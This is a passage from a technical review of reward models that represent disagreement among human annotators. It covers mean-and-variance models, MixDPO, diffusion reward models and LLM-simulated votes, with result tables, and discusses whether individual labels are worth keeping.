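| Everyone finds them equal | 0 | 0.25 | 0% | 2% | 95% | 2% | 0% |
| Nearly everyone prefers A | 2 | 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
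| People are divided | 0 | 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

Only the standard deviation distinguishes the equal pair from the divided one.

Recorded ties help the model estimate that standard deviation. If 60% of votes favour A and 40% favour B, a mean difference of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1 fits the votes, but so does a mean difference of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. With the cutoffs above, the first combination predicts ties from 37% of annotators and the second from 4%. The version by Siththaranjan and colleagues trains only on which response won, so it must infer the standard deviation less directly, from patterns across many pairs.

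To find disputed pairs, Zhang and colleagues look for large standard deviations and similar means. The weight they give to each comes from a separate set of 500 pairs. The table compares the results:

| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, AUROC | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
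| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and grades | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over the scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The version with ties and grades detects disputes better than Bradley–Terry, without losing accuracy. The last model detects them best in HelpSteer2, by identifying responses that some people would score 1 and others 5, but it is slightly less accurate.

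The improvement is modest. If 11% of pairs are strongly disputed and a developer flags the 11% that look most disputed, an AUROC of 0.615 with normally distributed scores means that only about one in five flagged pairs would be strongly disputed, compared with one in nine with random flagging. Removing the flagged pairs from training would mostly discard pairs that are not strongly disputed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a clearer effect in a case where they knew why the annotators disagreed. In Anthropic's dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. When a mean-and-variance model was trained on only one kind of label, differences between responses explained 77% or 89% of the variation in value, depending on the kind. When it was trained on both, the share fell to 53%, which correctly indicated a hidden influence on the labels.

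They then tested these models on jailbreaks, prompts written to get a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of the prompts. The two models that predict a range of values did worse when the researchers ranked answers by average value (30.5% and 32.1%). Ranking by a nearly worst-case value reduced those rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, but accuracy on helpfulness was about two points lower than the ordinary model's. This suggests information about disagreement can be useful even if people never see it. But two sets of instructions divide the labels more regularly than hundreds of annotators with different tastes would.

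### Responses judged by 25 people

Three to five annotators give only a rough idea of how divided people are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each item. The study used 50 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a metaphor about time, and collected 18,750 ratings of single responses and 12,500 judgments of pairs.

They compared the average human judgments with scores from 56 language models, six highly ranked reward models and four LLM judges. The correlations fell substantially on items that divided the annotators and on responses that people rated similarly. These results extend Zhang and colleagues' finding to more models and more judgments per item.

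However, their measure of disagreement for pairs doesn't separate disputes from ties. It is

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular response + ½ × ties) / all votes

Pair P (all ties) and pair Q (an even split) both get 0.5, the highest possible value, so the "disagreement" group can contain pairs whose responses everyone judged equal. Even the narrowest disagreement group contained the top 60% of pairs by disagreement, and the narrowest similar-quality group contained the top 60% by similarity, so at least a fifth of all pairs were in both.

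For single responses, Jiang and colleagues used entropy, which measures how evenly the ratings spread over the scale. A response that everyone gives a 3 has an entropy of zero, so entropy does capture agreement. But it doesn't depend on how far apart the ratings are, so a response with half 3s and half 4s has the same entropy as one with half 1s and half 5s.

Some of the fall in correlation is also a statistical effect. Pairs that divide people evenly have average preferences close to zero, which leaves little variation for a model to predict. If a model's scores correlate at 0.50 with the human averages overall, and those averages vary half as much in one group of pairs, the correlation there falls to 0.28 even if the model's errors are no larger. Comparing error sizes would show whether models judge divisive pairs less accurately.

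### Variation in the strength of preferences

MixDPO, which Imai and colleagues tested on PRISM and Community Alignment, addresses a different kind of variation between people. In ordinary DPO, β has the same value for every pair. MixDPO treats it as a random number that differs between judgments, and learns its distribution during training. The loss is

loss = −log (average over β of σ(β × Δ))

where Δ is the reward difference before multiplication by β. Suppose β × Δ is 0.2 for half of the judgments and 3.8 for the other half. The average probability of choosing A is then 76%, whereas a fixed β with the same average would give 88%. MixDPO can therefore recognise that some people choose less consistently than others.

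However, β is always positive, so in MixDPO everyone leans towards the same response. If the annotators split evenly, the loss is lowest at Δ = 0, so MixDPO represents a pair that divides people as if its two responses were equally good. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

This table shows how often each model's responses beat those from the same model before preference training, according to GPT-4-Turbo. The last two columns use different distributions for β:

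| Dataset | Language model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

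The log-normal version did better than DPO in all six cases, but only the 8.5-point gain with Pythia on PRISM was statistically significant. The gamma version beat DPO by a larger margin in three cases but did 11 and 17 points worse than DPO on Anthropic's data. Imai and colleagues argue that MixDPO behaves like ordinary DPO when people's preferences vary little, and they chose Anthropic's dataset as an example of such data. The gamma version's results on that dataset contradict this.

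The gains also don't show that the models better serve people with different tastes. One LLM judge decided every comparison, and Zhang and colleagues found that such a judge can be equally decisive whether or not people agree. Imai and colleagues report larger margins on recorded human choices in every demographic group they examined in PRISM, but a larger margin is an improvement only if people agree, and two people rarely judged the same pair in PRISM.

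### Distributions with more than one peak

A normal distribution has only one peak, so it poorly describes two opposing groups. If half of annotators significantly prefer A and the rest significantly prefer B, nobody declares a tie or a slight preference. With a mean difference of zero and a standard deviation of 2, Zhang and colleagues' model still predicts that 55% will do so.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, remove this restriction. Their model starts from random noise and turns it into a reward in several steps. Repeating this 32 times for one response produces 32 rewards, which can form separate clusters. They compared these with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings. The table shows how often the predicted rewards had more than one cluster:

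| Human ratings of the response | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| At most one point apart | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| At least two points apart | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% | 62.0% |

The model detects some of the division, but it also predicts several clusters for more than a third of the responses on which annotators nearly agreed. About 24% of HelpSteer2's responses had both low and high helpfulness ratings. If the table covers the whole dataset, that share rose to about 34% among responses for which the model predicted several clusters. Like Zhang and colleagues' model, it would be a weak filter.

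The model's predictions for helpfulness were closer to the human ratings than those of a baseline that gave every response the dataset's overall distribution of ratings. For correctness, the model did better than the baseline on one measure of distance and worse on two. Knowing the response therefore helped less than one might expect in predicting how people would disagree about its correctness.

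Wang, He and colleagues also use the predicted distributions to measure how certain their model is about each pair. Leaving out the 30% of pairs it is least certain about raises its accuracy on one benchmark of helpfulness from 80.8% to 88.1%. But the model counts as least certain when each response has a 50% chance of having the higher reward. That is true of two equally good responses and of two that divide people, so this use of the distributions again loses the distinction between the two kinds of pair.

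### Simulating disagreement with language models

Asking many people about every pair is expensive, so some researchers use language models to estimate how people would vote. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 to judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers. They converted the votes into a number m, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote, and trained a reward model with the loss −log σ(d − m).

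To test it, they asked three annotators to guess how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. These guesses stand in for a real vote. The table shows how closely the reward models' predictions correlated with the guesses:

| Type of pair | Ordinary loss | With simulated votes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with one correct answer (44 pairs) | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| Prompts with several good answers (106 pairs) | 0.572 | 0.626 |
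| Responses that paraphrase each other (26 pairs) | 0.631 | 0.652 |
| Responses that differ (124 pairs) | 0.640 | 0.686 |

The ordinary reward model was clearly worse on prompts with several good answers, but about equally good whether or not the responses were paraphrases. So subjective prompts, which invite disagreement, were a bigger problem than close pairs. The simulated votes helped a little, though 106 pairs are too few to be sure of the gain. When the votes split evenly, m is 0 and the loss is the ordinary one, which still treats the recorded choice as a win instead of training the model to score the responses equally.

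Votes from different language models would vary more than repeated answers from one model, but less than the number of models suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that on RewardBench, errors by leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42. Six of these judges provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges. Adding five smaller open models raised this to 3.8. A panel whose members make the same mistakes will often agree on pairs that divide people.

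Other results from 2026 are similar. In *LLMAdBench*, the majority verdict of eight judges was less accurate than one small model trained on human preferences. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, used DeepSeek v4-Pro as a judge. The model's scores correlated better with human evaluators' scores than the evaluators' scores did with each other. But it rated the best responses too high and the worst too low, and did not reproduce the diversity of human opinion. A high correlation with human scores is therefore not evidence that a judge can identify disputed pairs.

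### Keeping individual labels or combining them

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) argues that developers should collect and publish every annotator's label. It gives practical reasons, such as training reward models that predict disagreement and studying ties, but also regards preserving human differences as a goal in itself ("Selbstzweck" is German for "end in itself"). On this view, combining a dataset's labels loses something even if the resulting model performs equally well.

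Combined labels also cause problems in testing. If 60% of people prefer A, a model that predicts A with 60% probability describes them correctly, but a test against the majority label, which is always A, makes it look underconfident. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) and *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) discuss this problem with the usual tests of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, which studies ratings of cyberbullying, adds that a model that predicts the shares correctly may still represent some demographic groups better than others.

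The main practical argument for combining labels is that some disagreement is error, which majority votes partly correct. Xu and colleagues accept that errors are difficult to separate from real differences, but cite Zhang and colleagues' work as evidence that errors account for less than a quarter of disputes. As noted earlier, that work can't detect careless judgments. Majority voting doesn't solve this problem either, because it removes careless votes and sincere minority votes alike, and nobody can check afterwards which kind was removed.

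Training on individual labels also doesn't help by itself. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Bradley–Terry models trained on every label were slightly less accurate than those trained on majority labels, and no better at detecting disagreement. Developers who use the ordinary loss therefore have good reason to combine the labels first. But the mean-and-variance model learned something about disagreement from the same annotations, so the ordinary loss was at least part of the problem.

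A chatbot sometimes has to settle on one answer, because it must reply to each user. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which issues a single ruling by majority vote but publishes the dissenting opinions. Later judges can use those opinions, and a developer could likewise return to the minority votes when training a new model. They concede that this takes more computation and money.

Most of that cost comes from hiring several annotators for each pair. Keeping their individual votes adds little to it, and anyone can calculate a majority label from them later. If a developer keeps only the majority label, the votes can't be recovered. Publishing how many people gave each answer, including "tie", would be enough for Zhang and colleagues' model. Testing whether the same people keep disagreeing also requires an anonymous identifier for each annotator.
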